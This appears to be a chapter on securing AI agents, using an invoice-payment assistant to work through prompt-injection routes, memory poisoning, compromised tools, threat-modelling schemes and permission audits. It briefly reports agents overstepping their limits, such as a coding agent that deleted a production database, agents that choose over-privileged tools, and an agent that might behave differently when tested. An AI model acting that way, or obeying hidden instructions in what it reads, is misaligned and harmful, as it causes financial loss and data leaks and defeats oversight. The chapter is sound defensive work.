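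That doesn't contradict the 0 of 129 in the browser test. Rehberger was repeating one attack that he had developed for a different product, and 80% is his best rate for it, not an average over many scenarios. But his result does show that users of Claude Code could infer little from a zero for one model and one mode in Cowork. Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed, so they also seem to disagree about which policy the product is supposed to enforce.

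Security fixes can move a weakness elsewhere. Meged says that each of Anthropic's patches closed the hole he had reported but also showed him where the boundary now lay, and therefore where to look next. He does not think the fixes were careless, but he argues that treating every finding as a separate bug leaves the shared cause in place. He thinks the cause is that later parts of a harness rely on an earlier part's classification of something as safe without checking whether it still holds.

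### What a more robust model can do

None of this makes the model unimportant. For attacks that go through the model, a rough formula for the expected annual loss is

N × r × m × h × L

where N is the number of hostile messages, r the chance that one reaches the model, m the chance that the model then follows it, h the chance that the harness lets the resulting action through, and L the loss if it does. A benchmark of the model mainly measures m. If everything else stays the same, halving m halves the loss in every system, whatever its tools. The vendor can make this improvement once for all its customers, most of whom will never audit a harness.

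Anthropic's figures support this to some extent. In the browser test without safeguards, replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 3.70%. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic compared four models with no safeguards, with its old safeguards and with improved ones. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate each time, at 8.0%, 7.6% and 1.4%, but the order of the other models changed. Haiku 4.5 was second best without safeguards, at 12.0%, and last with the improved ones, at 2.4%.

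The argument has two weak points. First, the model has to be more robust at the job in question, and Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 show that a model can be ahead in one kind of work and behind in another. Second, everything else rarely stays the same, because a company that trusts its new model more is likely to let it do more. Suppose the success rate of attacks on the payer falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the company responds by raising the most that a hijack could cost from £2,000 to £40,000. The expected loss then doubles, from £1,000 to £2,000 a year, although attacks succeed a tenth as often. The formula also leaves out attacks that no value of m can reduce, such as the one on Gemini CLI that took effect before the first prompt.

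Defenders of benchmarks also reply that testers can benchmark whole products, not only models, as Anthropic's browser test did with Cowork. Intuit encourages companies to write ASTRA scenarios with their own tools and rules, 1Password has released SCAM's code for anyone to use, and Ghosh and colleagues designed their method so that a developer can rerun the same attacks on each new version. A company that benchmarked its own deployment, and repeated the tests after every change, would mostly satisfy the third and fourth premises.

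Few accounts departments could afford to run 2,310 attacks after every update. A product test by the vendor is cheaper for the buyer but covers only the vendor's default setup, before anyone has connected a shared drive and a bank. Tests also detect only the harms that somebody thought to check for, and more testing of the same kind doesn't remove that limit. By Meged's account, Anthropic already ran dozens of checks in its pipeline. He got past them by following each output to the next component that used it and asking what that component was allowed to do.

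## Threat modelling an agent

Meged found leaks in coding agents by following each output to whatever used it next. Threat modelling turns that habit into a procedure. A threat model is a structured account of what needs protecting, from whom, and how an attack could reach it. The accounts department can write one before running any tests, because it is based on a description of the deployment, not on the AI model's behaviour.

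The analyst lists the assets, draws the data flows, marks the trust boundaries, and lists the adversaries and their entry points. From these, the analyst derives the attack routes and ranks them, then either assigns a control to each route or records a decision to accept the risk.

### Drawing the system

Suppose the invoice assistant has gained two features since the clerk started using it. It now keeps notes between runs and uses another company's tool to read scanned invoices.

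Besides assets such as the company's money and documents, the list should include the supplier register and the assistant's notes, which the department may not think of as valuable. The register determines where money can go, and the notes influence every later run.

To map the data flows, the analyst draws a box for each component and an arrow wherever data or requests pass between two of them. Emails, files, old notes and the text of scanned invoices go into the prompt, and the assistant produces payment requests, outgoing emails, new notes and a summary for the clerk. The diagram also needs an arrow for the nightly program that updates the register from the notes. An analyst who looks only at the assistant's own tools will miss that program.

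A trust boundary is a place where data or requests pass between parts of a system that the company trusts to different degrees. One lies between the outside world and the inbox, another between the scanning tool and the prompt, and another between the model and the harness, which holds the bank credentials. In ordinary software, an analyst can often follow one piece of data through the program separately from the rest. That doesn't work inside a language model, where the clerk's request and a stranger's email become a single sequence of tokens. A cautious rule is to trust the output only as much as the least trusted input:

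T(output) = min T(xᵢ), taken over every item xᵢ in the prompt

Suppose the clerk's words have trust level 2, a registered supplier's have 1 and a stranger's have 0. Any payment request that the model writes after opening a stranger's email then has level 0, however sensible it looks. So does any note from that run. If the assistant reads the note three weeks later, the new run also drops to level 0, even if all of that day's emails come from registered suppliers.

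An agent can apply this rule only if it records where its notes came from. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that studies attackers' methods, found that the open-source agent OpenClaw stored web pages, the user's commands and the output of third-party add-ons in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates.

### From entry points to a ranked list

The invoice assistant's adversaries include a stranger who can email the inbox, a criminal who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox, a contractor who can put files on the drive, and anyone who controls the scanning tool. Each has a different entry point and knows different things about the company.

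An attack route is a path through the diagram from an entry point to an asset. Tracing routes backwards is usually quicker. The assistant can do harm only by paying someone, emailing something, writing a note or misleading the clerk. For each of these, the analyst asks what text would have to be in the prompt and who could put it there. *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, recommends that assessors map harms in a similar way, starting from an agent's capabilities and permissions.

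Ranking threats is the weakest step, because the usual method multiplies likelihood by impact and nobody has good figures for likelihood. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, ran into this problem with its August 2026 list for applications built on language models. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), practitioners' votes counted for 75% of the ranking and data from 6,639 real incidents for 25%. Prompt injection came first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to stop injection, so that few successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if such attacks were rare or if victims didn't notice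 them.

For a single deployment, a rough ranking of routes is enough. The analyst can rank them by the size of the loss, then move a route up if a stranger can start it or if nobody can undo the result. Mallah argues that an assessment that ignores reversibility will underestimate the consequences of failure. A bank transfer may be impossible to reverse, whereas the clerk can fix a misfiled email in seconds. A benchmark score for the model is useful here as one piece of evidence about likelihood.

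### Where STRIDE fits badly

Analysts often use a checklist to find attack routes they would otherwise overlook. The best known is Microsoft's STRIDE, named after the initials of its six threat categories.

| Category | Where it fits the invoice assistant | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone else | A fraudster forges a supplier's address | Hidden text works from the sender's real address, and the resulting payment request really does come from the assistant |
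| Tampering: changing data without permission | An intruder edits the supplier register | The assistant writes the false note itself, with permission |
| Repudiation: denying an action that no record can prove | The clerk denies having asked for a payment | The log shows which payment the assistant requested, but perhaps not which of forty emails prompted it |
| Information disclosure: exposing data to the wrong people | An outsider gets into the shared drive | The assistant sends the file with its normal email tool, after opening it with its normal search tool |
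| Denial of service: making a system unavailable | Someone floods the inbox | One email may be enough if it persuades the model to stop work or repeat a task endlessly |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining permissions one was not given | Someone steals the harness administrator's password | Nobody's permissions change, because the fraudster uses the ones the assistant already has |

An experienced analyst could still classify the invoice fraud as elevation of privilege. A less experienced one could confirm that the sender is genuine, the connection is encrypted and the assistant is allowed to make payments, and never find the fraud. All six categories are also defined in terms of an attacker.

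Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, considers STRIDE a reasonable starting point for agents but says it needs many additions, especially for autonomous behaviour, interacting agents and attacks on machine learning. The security consultancy Bishop Fox takes a similar approach in *Taking Maestro in Stride*. It considers STRIDE suitable for components with predictable behaviour and clear roles, but switches to Huang's scheme once a flight-booking assistant can reach outside vendors, company approvals and employee data.

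### Schemes written for agents

Huang published that scheme, MAESTRO, through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It divides an agent system into seven layers, each with its own list of threats:

1. foundation models
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability
6. security and compliance
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and business applications

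For the invoice assistant, the inbox, drive and notes belong to layer 2, the harness to layer 3, the logs to layer 5 and the clerk's side of the system to layer 7. After examining each layer, the analyst looks for threats that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and uses that access to poison the agent's data store, which corrupts the next version of the model.

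The layers make an analyst look at parts of the system that are easy to forget, such as the assistant's logs, which could leak contracts. Huang lists leaks through logs and dashboards under layer 5. The layers don't determine where a threat belongs, though. Huang puts manipulation of an agent's goals and misuse of its tools in layer 7 and compromised retrieval systems in layer 2, so two analysts could reasonably file the same hostile email under different layers.

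The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is shorter and easier to use as a checklist. It lists a real incident for six of its ten entries. The descriptions below condense those in *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the project's leaders.

| Entry | What it covers | For the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Planted text replaces the user's goal | A hidden line in an email changes the payee |
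| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | It emails a contract to a stranger |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent uses authority it should not have inherited | It uses a bank password found on the drive |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside component is malicious or compromised | The scanning tool alters account numbers |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent generates or runs unsafe code | Does not apply unless the company adds a tool that runs code |
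| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False stored information steers later tasks | A note records the wrong bank details |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Attackers forge or alter messages between agents | Does not apply, since the assistant works alone |
| 8. Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected systems | The nightly program copies a false note into the register |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds convincing | The clerk approves a payment that the assistant calls verified |
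| 10. Rogue agents | A misaligned or compromised agent departs from its purpose | It pays disputed invoices to clear a backlog |

Writing down why an entry doesn't apply is useful, because a later change can make the reason false. For example, if the company lets the assistant negotiate with a supplier's agent, entry 7 will apply.

The entries overlap considerably. A fraudulent email that hijacks the assistant, misuses its payment tool and deceives the clerk falls under at least three of them. OWASP connects prompt injection with six of the ten, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). A buyer who hears that a vendor has "covered" eight entries therefore learns little about how many attack routes remain open.

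MITRE's ATLAS is a much larger catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. It groups techniques by tactic (the attacker's immediate aim, such as getting in or stealing credentials) and adds case studies and mitigations. It helps most with ranking threats. In the OpenClaw investigation, MITRE marked each group of techniques as either demonstrated by researchers or already used by attackers, which gives an analyst some evidence of how likely they are. MITRE listed mitigations as "Still Under Investigation" for an agent that escapes its closed-off environment or switches off its own security settings.

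Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, object to lists that mix the way an attack gets in with the harm it does. AgentCanary is a benchmark, but its designers first built a grid of risks. One side has five entries:

- the user's own requests
- untrusted external content
- a compromised tool or add-on
- persistent memory
- "intrinsic failures", where nobody attacks

The other side has seven impacts: damage to the local environment, exposure of data, contamination of the agent's stored state, loss of control over privileges, network attacks, business abuse such as phishing, and financial harm. This gives 5 × 7 = 35 combinations, though Li and colleagues do not claim that all are equally common or feasible.

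Contaminated memory appears in the grid as both an entry point and an impact, which helps analysts trace attacks that take weeks. When a fraudster's email gets a false account number into the assistant's notes, the entry point is external content and the impact is contaminated memory. When the assistant later pays that account, the entry point is memory and the impact is financial. An analyst who treats these as separate incidents could rate the first as minor because the assistant only wrote a wrong note.

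### The invoice assistant's threat table

The table gives the main routes for the invoice assistant, roughly in order of priority.

| Route | Consequence | Control or accepted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email tells the assistant to pay a new account | The week's payments go to a fraudster | The harness pays only accounts in the supplier register |
| A false account number gets into the notes, and the nightly program copies it to the register | The same loss some weeks later, with the control above working as designed | Only a person may change the register, after phoning the supplier on a known number |
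| An update to the scanning tool makes it alter account numbers or copy invoices to its maker | Misdirected payments, or a leak of prices | The register check covers payments; the company fixes the tool's version, reviews updates and restricts where the tool can send data |
| An email gets the assistant to open a confidential file and send it out | A leak of contracts or passwords | The company moves passwords off the drive, and the harness blocks outside email after a confidential file has been opened |
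| The assistant reports that it has verified a payment which is in fact fraudulent | The clerk approves it | The approval screen takes the account details from the register and bank request, not from the assistant's summary |
| The clerk asks the assistant to clear the backlog, and it pays invoices that are in dispute | Overpayment to real suppliers, which the company may recover | The harness refuses disputed invoices and caps the daily total |
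| A stranger gets a pointless reply | Slight embarrassment | Accepted |

The second row best shows why the method is useful. Tests of the payment rule alone would miss this route, but the analyst finds it by following an arrow that doesn't touch the payment tool.

The scanning tool needs more than one review. Help Net Security describes postmark-mcp, a tool package whose publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding a single line of code that sent data out. It also describes a compromised version of LiteLLM, a component of many agent frameworks, that was available for three hours in March 2026 and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in that period. A company that installed every update immediately could have been among those affected, even if it had examined the original carefully.

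The fifth row is close to an example in Sotiropoulos's slides. In it, a poisoned memory entry leads an assistant to report that a supplier payment meets policy requirements, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment. The approval step fails because the employee relies on the assistant, which the attacker controls.

### Harm without an attacker

In the backlog row, the clerk's request is honest and every email is genuine, so there is no adversary and no entry point. The assistant exceeds its task because it takes "clear the backlog" to include invoices the company is disputing.

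Chhabra and colleagues describe two ordinary ways this can happen: a badly worded request can accidentally override an agent's standing instructions, and the agent's behaviour can drift over a long conversation. Sotiropoulos gives a more drastic case, in which a coding agent on the Replit platform invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations.

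Li and colleagues include 55 such tasks in AgentCanary, with requests that are vague, urgent or hard to reverse. They point out that these tasks contain no injected instruction for the agent to spot. To pass, it has to notice that it is unsure, and then check, narrow the task or ask. A filter that scans incoming email for attacks likewise does not help with the backlog, but a daily cap in the harness limits the loss whether the cause is a fraudster or a misunderstanding. An analyst can find these cases by asking, for each tool, what is the worst harm the agent could do with it by plausibly misreading an honest request.

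Mallah goes further, arguing that assessors should treat an agent as a possible insider threat. An agent with legitimate access could gradually collect data and credentials through steps the company permits individually, and a capable one might behave differently when it detects a test. This risk seems less pressing than the backlog for an invoice assistant that runs for a few minutes at a time. It matters more for agents that keep credentials and notes for months, and the company can reduce it by limiting what the assistant may keep.

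### Choosing tests from the table

With a threat table, the department can judge whether a benchmark is relevant before looking at the score. For each row, it checks which of the benchmark's test cases follow the route described there.

AgentDojo covers part of the first and fourth rows. Its bank and office suites resemble the invoice assistant's work more than its Slack and travel suites do, so their results are more relevant than the overall average. But the office inbox and the bank are in separate environments, so no case tests whether a hostile email in the inbox can lead to a payment from the bank.

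Other rows have no AgentDojo cases. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, AgentDojo and InjecAgent each cover only one of AgentCanary's five risk entries, untrusted external content. Agent Security Bench also covers direct injection and contaminated memory, but not poisoned add-ons or failures without an attacker. Li and colleagues created AgentCanary and gave it a tick in every column, but the gaps they report in the other benchmarks are easy to check. AgentDojo doesn't test the notes, the scanning tool or the backlog, so a low attack success rate on it is not evidence that they are secure.

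AgentCanary would fill some of these gaps. Of its 496 basic tasks, 104 start with contaminated memory and 110 with a malicious add-on. Another 181 involve hidden instructions in external content, including 69 in email, chat and calendars and 39 in financial services. In tests of twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, agents often failed to recognise attacks, particularly those using compromised add-ons, stored state or long series of steps. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason to move the second and third rows of the table up.

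AgentCanary records separately whether harm occurred, whether the agent recognised the danger and whether it finished the legitimate task. This distinguishes an agent that recognised a fraud from one that the harness stopped. But language models assign all three scores, and an attack may mislead them as well as the agent.

No public benchmark includes this company's nightly program, so the department has to write its own test, which involves putting a false account number in the notes, letting the program run, requesting a payment and checking which account receives the money. Mallah recommends trying injections through every data source the agent will read, in a copy of the full production environment with all its tools.

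Some rows can be tested without attacking the model. To test the rule in the first row, a tester can send the harness a payment request for an unregistered account, as though a fraudster already controlled the model. If the harness pays, the control has failed. If it refuses, the tester still has to try variations, such as a registered supplier whose account number has one different digit. The result does not depend on how persuasive the fraudster's email is. The department can learn more about its largest loss from a few dozen of these checks than from thousands of injection attempts against the model.

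### How far to trust a threat model

Evidence that threat modelling finds the right threats in agents is thin, and much of it comes from people who promote a particular scheme. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, describe a STRIDE-based scanner that missed an agent-specific route across three trust boundaries until they added MAESTRO. This supports the complaint about STRIDE, but Huang created MAESTRO, and one example can't show how often the difference matters. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, applied MAESTRO to a prototype network-monitoring agent, but a case study of one system does not show whether other analysts, or the same analysts using another method, would have found the same threats.

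For OWASP's list of risks in language-model applications, practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. This hints that expert judgement can be unreliable, although ranking broad categories across an industry is a different task from finding attack routes in one system. It would still be unwise to treat one analyst's ranking of threats as a measurement.

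A company can get some idea of what it has missed by having two people work separately. If they find n₁ and n₂ routes, with m in common, a rough estimate of the total is

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

Two analysts can estimate how many attack routes an agent has by listing them separately and comparing the lists, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. The estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the number of routes on both lists. If one analyst finds 12 routes, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same, the estimate is 15. Together they have found 14, so about one is missing. If only 4 are the same, the estimate is 30 and they have found 18, so about 12 are missing. The formula assumes that the analysts work independently and that all routes are equally easy to find. Two people trained on the same checklist will share blind spots, which makes the overlap too large and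 the estimate too low.

A language model could supply the second list. Some playbooks have a coding agent interview the analyst using MAESTRO and then draft the threat model. There is little good evidence on the quality of these drafts. A draft can have an entry for every layer and still omit the nightly program, because the model can include that program only if someone mentions it or gives the model access to the code. The human analyst should finish their own list first so that the two lists are independent.

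The most serious objection to threat modelling is that no threat model can be proved complete, though the same is true of tests. This is less of a problem for consequences than for attacks. Nobody can list every email that might deceive the assistant, but an analyst can go through all the functions of its tools. The list of consequences is still longer than it first looks, because it must include combinations of tools and side effects outside them, such as the image link that leaked an address from NVIDIA's research assistant.

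The objection that a threat model depends on its analyst is harder to answer when the analyst works for the vendor. Mallah argues that self-assessment is never sufficient and that people without a commercial interest in the deployment should identify the risks. A small accounts department may not be able to afford an outside assessor, but it can at least ask the vendor for the threat table and look for rows that end in "accepted".

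Threat models also age quickly. According to Help Net Security, seven of the agent projects that OWASP tracks release updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours. Threat-modelling schemes change too. Zenity, a security company, worked with MITRE to add 14 agent techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS, including the poisoning of an agent's context. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 additions from a wider industry project and a move to monthly releases. MAESTRO had seven layers in February 2025. In June 2026, Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026) expanded it to ten and opened the new version for peer review. The layers now fall into three domains, which cover infrastructure and knowledge, the agent's actions, and governance (Cloud Security Alliance, *AI Agents*, 2026).

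The accounts department does not have to start again for every new model version, because its table depends mainly on who can write to what and which tools the assistant has. A new version changes the likelihoods but leaves most of the routes in place. A new tool, a new data source or a wider permission is a reason to redraw the diagram, but this works only if somebody notices the change. When postmark-mcp's publisher added the line that sent data out, every customer's diagram was missing that data flow. The diagram also shows only what the company believes the assistant may do, and the credentials in the harness may allow much more.

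## Auditing an agent's permissions

A permission audit finds out what an agent's credentials really allow, and compares that with what its task requires and what it actually does.

An audit of an agent's permissions applies the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits what an intruder gains by taking over a program and how much damage a program's errors can do.

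### Granted, needed and used

"Access to the shared drive" is too vague to audit, because reading a file and deleting it are different permissions. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, treat a permission as a pair: an operation and the resource it acts on. An auditor can then list three sets of pairs. G contains the permissions the agent holds, N those its task requires, and U those the logs show it using. The differences between the sets are the findings (A \ B means everything in A that is not in B):

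Excess = G \ N

Unexplained use = U \ N

Shortfall = N \ G

Permissions the agent doesn't need do nothing for the company, and anyone who hijacks the agent can use them. Unexplained use of permissions may be a sign that someone has already hijacked the agent, or that the agent has been exceeding its task. An agent without the permissions it needs will fail, and a busy owner may be tempted to fix the problem with a much broader credential.

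Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of access token, a string that a program presents instead of a password. With that token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs just two read-only tools in that repository.

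Removing every permission that doesn't appear in the logs is no substitute for working out which ones the agent needs, because logs can miss permissions that are rarely used. If one task in 50 needs a certain permission, the chance that it never appears in a log of 100 tasks is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Parkinson and colleagues also point out that regular use of a permission shows that the work calls for it, but not that the agent can safely hold it all the time.

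### Carrying out the audit

The auditor first lists the agent's identities, credentials and tools, and the scope of each. If the invoice assistant uses the clerk's own login, it has all of the clerk's permissions, and the logs may not show which of them took an action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns security teams that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent is authorised to take.

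Tool descriptions are an unreliable guide to what tools can do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort 120 tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting, using only their names, descriptions and input formats. Simulated bans on each type of action then missed 14% of the tools they should have covered. Inspecting the software gives better evidence. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) present a toolkit for MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. The toolkit searches the code of Python servers for risky patterns and also runs servers in a sandbox to see what they do. It can report that a server runs commands, but a person still has to decide whether the task needs that.

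The next step is to trace the permissions that the agent holds indirectly. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause the deployment to do, including through credentials that a tool server keeps for itself. By that definition, the invoice assistant has the authority to change the supplier register. Its settings list no permission for the register, but the nightly program copies the assistant's notes there.

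The auditor then compares the inventory with the logs and removes or narrows any permissions the task doesn't need. Restricting the agent's credentials is usually the best way to do this. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), most programs that connect agents to MCP servers gave users no easy way to limit an agent to a safe subset of tools. But a GitHub token that can only read one repository limits the agent regardless of which tools it has.

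An audit also goes out of date. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* found that almost all of these programs enable new tools as soon as a server adds them, so if an update added a tool for deleting repositories, every connected agent would get it without anyone's approval. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a slower change in which new features request extra permissions that nobody withdraws when the features are removed.

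### The invoice assistant before and after

Suppose the accounts department audits its assistant using three months of logs, before implementing any of the controls from its threat table.

| Permission held | What the task requires | What the logs show | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, move and delete all mail in the inbox | Reading | Reading only | Read only |
| Read and write every folder on the drive | Reading purchase orders and delivery notes | Reading in those two folders, and one personnel file | Read those two folders; investigate the personnel file |
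| Email anyone, with attachments | Answering suppliers' questions | Emails to registered suppliers, none with attachments | Registered suppliers only, no attachments |
| Pay any account, up to £250,000 a day | Paying registered suppliers about £40,000 a week | No week above £46,000 | Registered accounts only, up to £50,000 a week |
| Change the payment limits at the bank, which came with the credential | Nothing | Never used | Remove |
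| Write notes, which the nightly program copies to the register | Writing notes | Notes every day, four changes to the register | Keep the notes; investigate the four changes; only a person changes the register |
| Send data to any internet address through the scanning tool | Contact with the tool maker's server | Contact with that server only | Block all other addresses |

The logs contain two unexplained uses of the agent's permissions. The agent may have opened the personnel file because of a badly worded search, and the four register changes may be genuine updates from suppliers. But nobody would have looked into either without the comparison.

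The audit also lets the department state the assistant's blast radius, the worst that a full hijack could do. Suppose the company keeps £600,000 in the account and the clerk checks the bank statement every Monday, so that a fraud could run for five working days. Before the audit, the most that the company could lose in payments was

min(£600,000, 5 × £250,000) = £600,000

An attacker could empty the account by the third day. With the new cap, the limit is £50,000.

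| What is at risk | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The whole balance, to any account | £50,000, to registered suppliers |
| Documents | Everything on the drive, to anyone | The text of purchase orders and delivery notes, to registered suppliers; scanned invoices, to the tool's maker |
| Records | Deleted mail and files, a falsified register | False notes |
| The company's name | Fraudulent emails to anyone | Fraudulent emails to registered suppliers |

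The money row still understates the risk before the new limits, because the drive held the bank portal password. An attacker who obtained it could have continued the attack without the assistant. Under the new limits, an outsider can make the company pay real suppliers early or twice but can't collect the money, although a dishonest supplier could.

These figures assume that the attack has succeeded, so they don't depend on an attack success rate. They also assume that the harness and the bank enforce the limits, which the department can test directly.

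### How common excess permissions are

Excess permissions are common in ordinary computing. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Neither figure is about AI agents, and the first overstates the excess if some of the unused permissions are needed for rare tasks.

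The evidence on agents' tools is less direct. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examined 2,562 MCP servers and found that 1,438 used network functions, 1,237 used system functions and 613 used file functions. Some tools need such access, as a weather tool needs the network, so these counts don't show how much of it was unnecessary. *AgentBound* (2025), which proposes a way to confine MCP servers, reports that earlier studies found they often access sensitive resources without good reason. GitHub's official server offered over 90 tools in late 2025, including ones for deleting files and logs, which is more than most tasks need.

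Agents also tend to use permissions they don't need. In a 544-scenario test cited by Parkinson and colleagues, 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, although one with fewer privileges would have been enough. An audit based on logs alone would record those choices as legitimate use.

According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution risk*, the company Noma Security distinguishes MCP servers from skills, which are written instructions that an agent loads into its prompt. An auditor can watch the calls to a server and match them to known actions, but a skill's effect depends on the rest of the conversation, so nobody can list in advance what it will lead the agent to do.

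Ox Security, another vendor, analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions were involved in 22% of the MCP servers and 26% of the skills that Ox flagged as suspicious. Because these are shares of flagged components, they don't show how common such attacks are among all servers and skills. They also measure malice rather than excess permissions. Ox also found that 67% of servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where a customer can't check the code. This is more relevant to an audit, because the department can record what such a tool did last month but can't tell whether the same code is running today.

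Together, these figures make it likely that most agents have more permissions than they need. None of them compares all three sets for a large number of deployed agents, so the size of the excess is unknown.

### Two tests for dangerous combinations

Auditing an agent's permissions one at a time can miss dangerous combinations of permissions that are each acceptable alone. Auditors can use two simple tests to assess the permissions in combination.

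Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, proposed the lethal trifecta. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists its three parts:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images could reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

He argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into sending them private data, and that anyone who combines tools from different sources should entirely avoid giving an agent all three. His definition of external communication is broad and includes loading an image from an outside address or showing the user a link to click. GitHub's MCP server had all three on its own, because it could read public issues, access private repositories and publish proposed changes.

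Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

A session here lasts until the agent restarts with a fresh context window, the text the model can process at one time. If a task needs all three in one session, Meta says the agent should not run autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

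Any agent with the trifecta also has Meta's three properties, but the reverse is not true, because Meta's list also includes access to sensitive systems and the ability to change state. The table applies both tests to four versions of the invoice assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Lethal trifecta? | All three of Meta's properties? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox and the drive, and email anyone | Yes | Yes | It sends a contract to a stranger |
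| Read the inbox and edit the supplier register, but send nothing out | No | Yes | It replaces a supplier's account number with a fraudster's |
| Read the inbox and the drive, and write plain-text summaries for the clerk | No | No | A false summary persuades the clerk to pay a fraudster |
| Read only the clerk's requests and the company's own records, and pay suppliers | No | No | It misunderstands a request and pays disputed invoices |

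The tests give different results for the second assistant, and Meta's Rule of Two correctly flags it. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, agrees that the trifecta covers only data theft and that the Rule of Two fills this gap.

The last two assistants pass both tests but can still do harm. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, and it classes misinformation in an agent's answers as a lower-consequence outcome. If the clerk pays the amounts in the summary without checking them, such misinformation could cost a week's payments.

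Willison also objected that an agent with only [A] and [C] could still cause harm, although Meta's original diagram marked that pair as safe. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta then relabelled the pairs "lower risk". The reply is consistent, but it makes the result depend on what the assessor considers sensitive. A department that doesn't consider the assistant's notes sensitive would let it read strangers' emails and write notes without supervision, and the nightly program would then act on those notes.

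Counting properties by session creates a similar gap. An assistant could read a hostile email and write a note in one session, then read the note and pay a supplier in the next. Each session seems to have only two properties unless somebody recorded that the note came from a stranger's email. The trifecta isn't limited to a single session, so someone applying it to the whole agent is less likely to miss a leak that takes two sessions.

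Neither test measures how much damage an agent's permissions allow. An assistant that can pay out £50 gets the same result as one that can pay out £250,000, so the tests can't replace the audit. Meta describes its Rule of Two as a supplement to least privilege.

### When the work needs all three

The main practical objection to both tests is that they rule out the agents people want. A sponsored article in SC Media argues that practitioners want an agent to read their data, understand outside information and act on it, and that pilot projects fail when companies constrain agents too much. According to the AI Risk Quadrant, a rating of agent products, 98 of 100 agents have the full trifecta, so a test that fails agents for having it does little to help a buyer choose between them.

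Meta proposes restricting one property without removing it. Its example is an email agent that may process messages only from trustworthy senders, or write only to trusted recipients. The audited invoice assistant comes close to the second design, since it can email and pay only registered suppliers. But a criminal who has taken over a supplier's mailbox can both send it hostile text and receive its replies. It is therefore prudent to assume that the assistant still has all three properties and needs supervision, although it can now lose only a twelfth as much money.

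The tests are more useful for deciding which permission to restrict first. The assistant has to read outsiders' emails to process invoices, and it needs access to the bank to pay them. It doesn't need attachments, unregistered payees or most of the drive, so the audit removed its access to those.

### Open-ended tasks and temporary permissions

An audit requires someone to specify what permissions the task needs. This is feasible for an agent that processes invoices but harder for a general-purpose agent. The GitHub assistant may have to summarise issues in one task, repair code in the next, and open another repository in a third. If it permanently holds the permissions for all three tasks, it has more access than it needs during any one of them.

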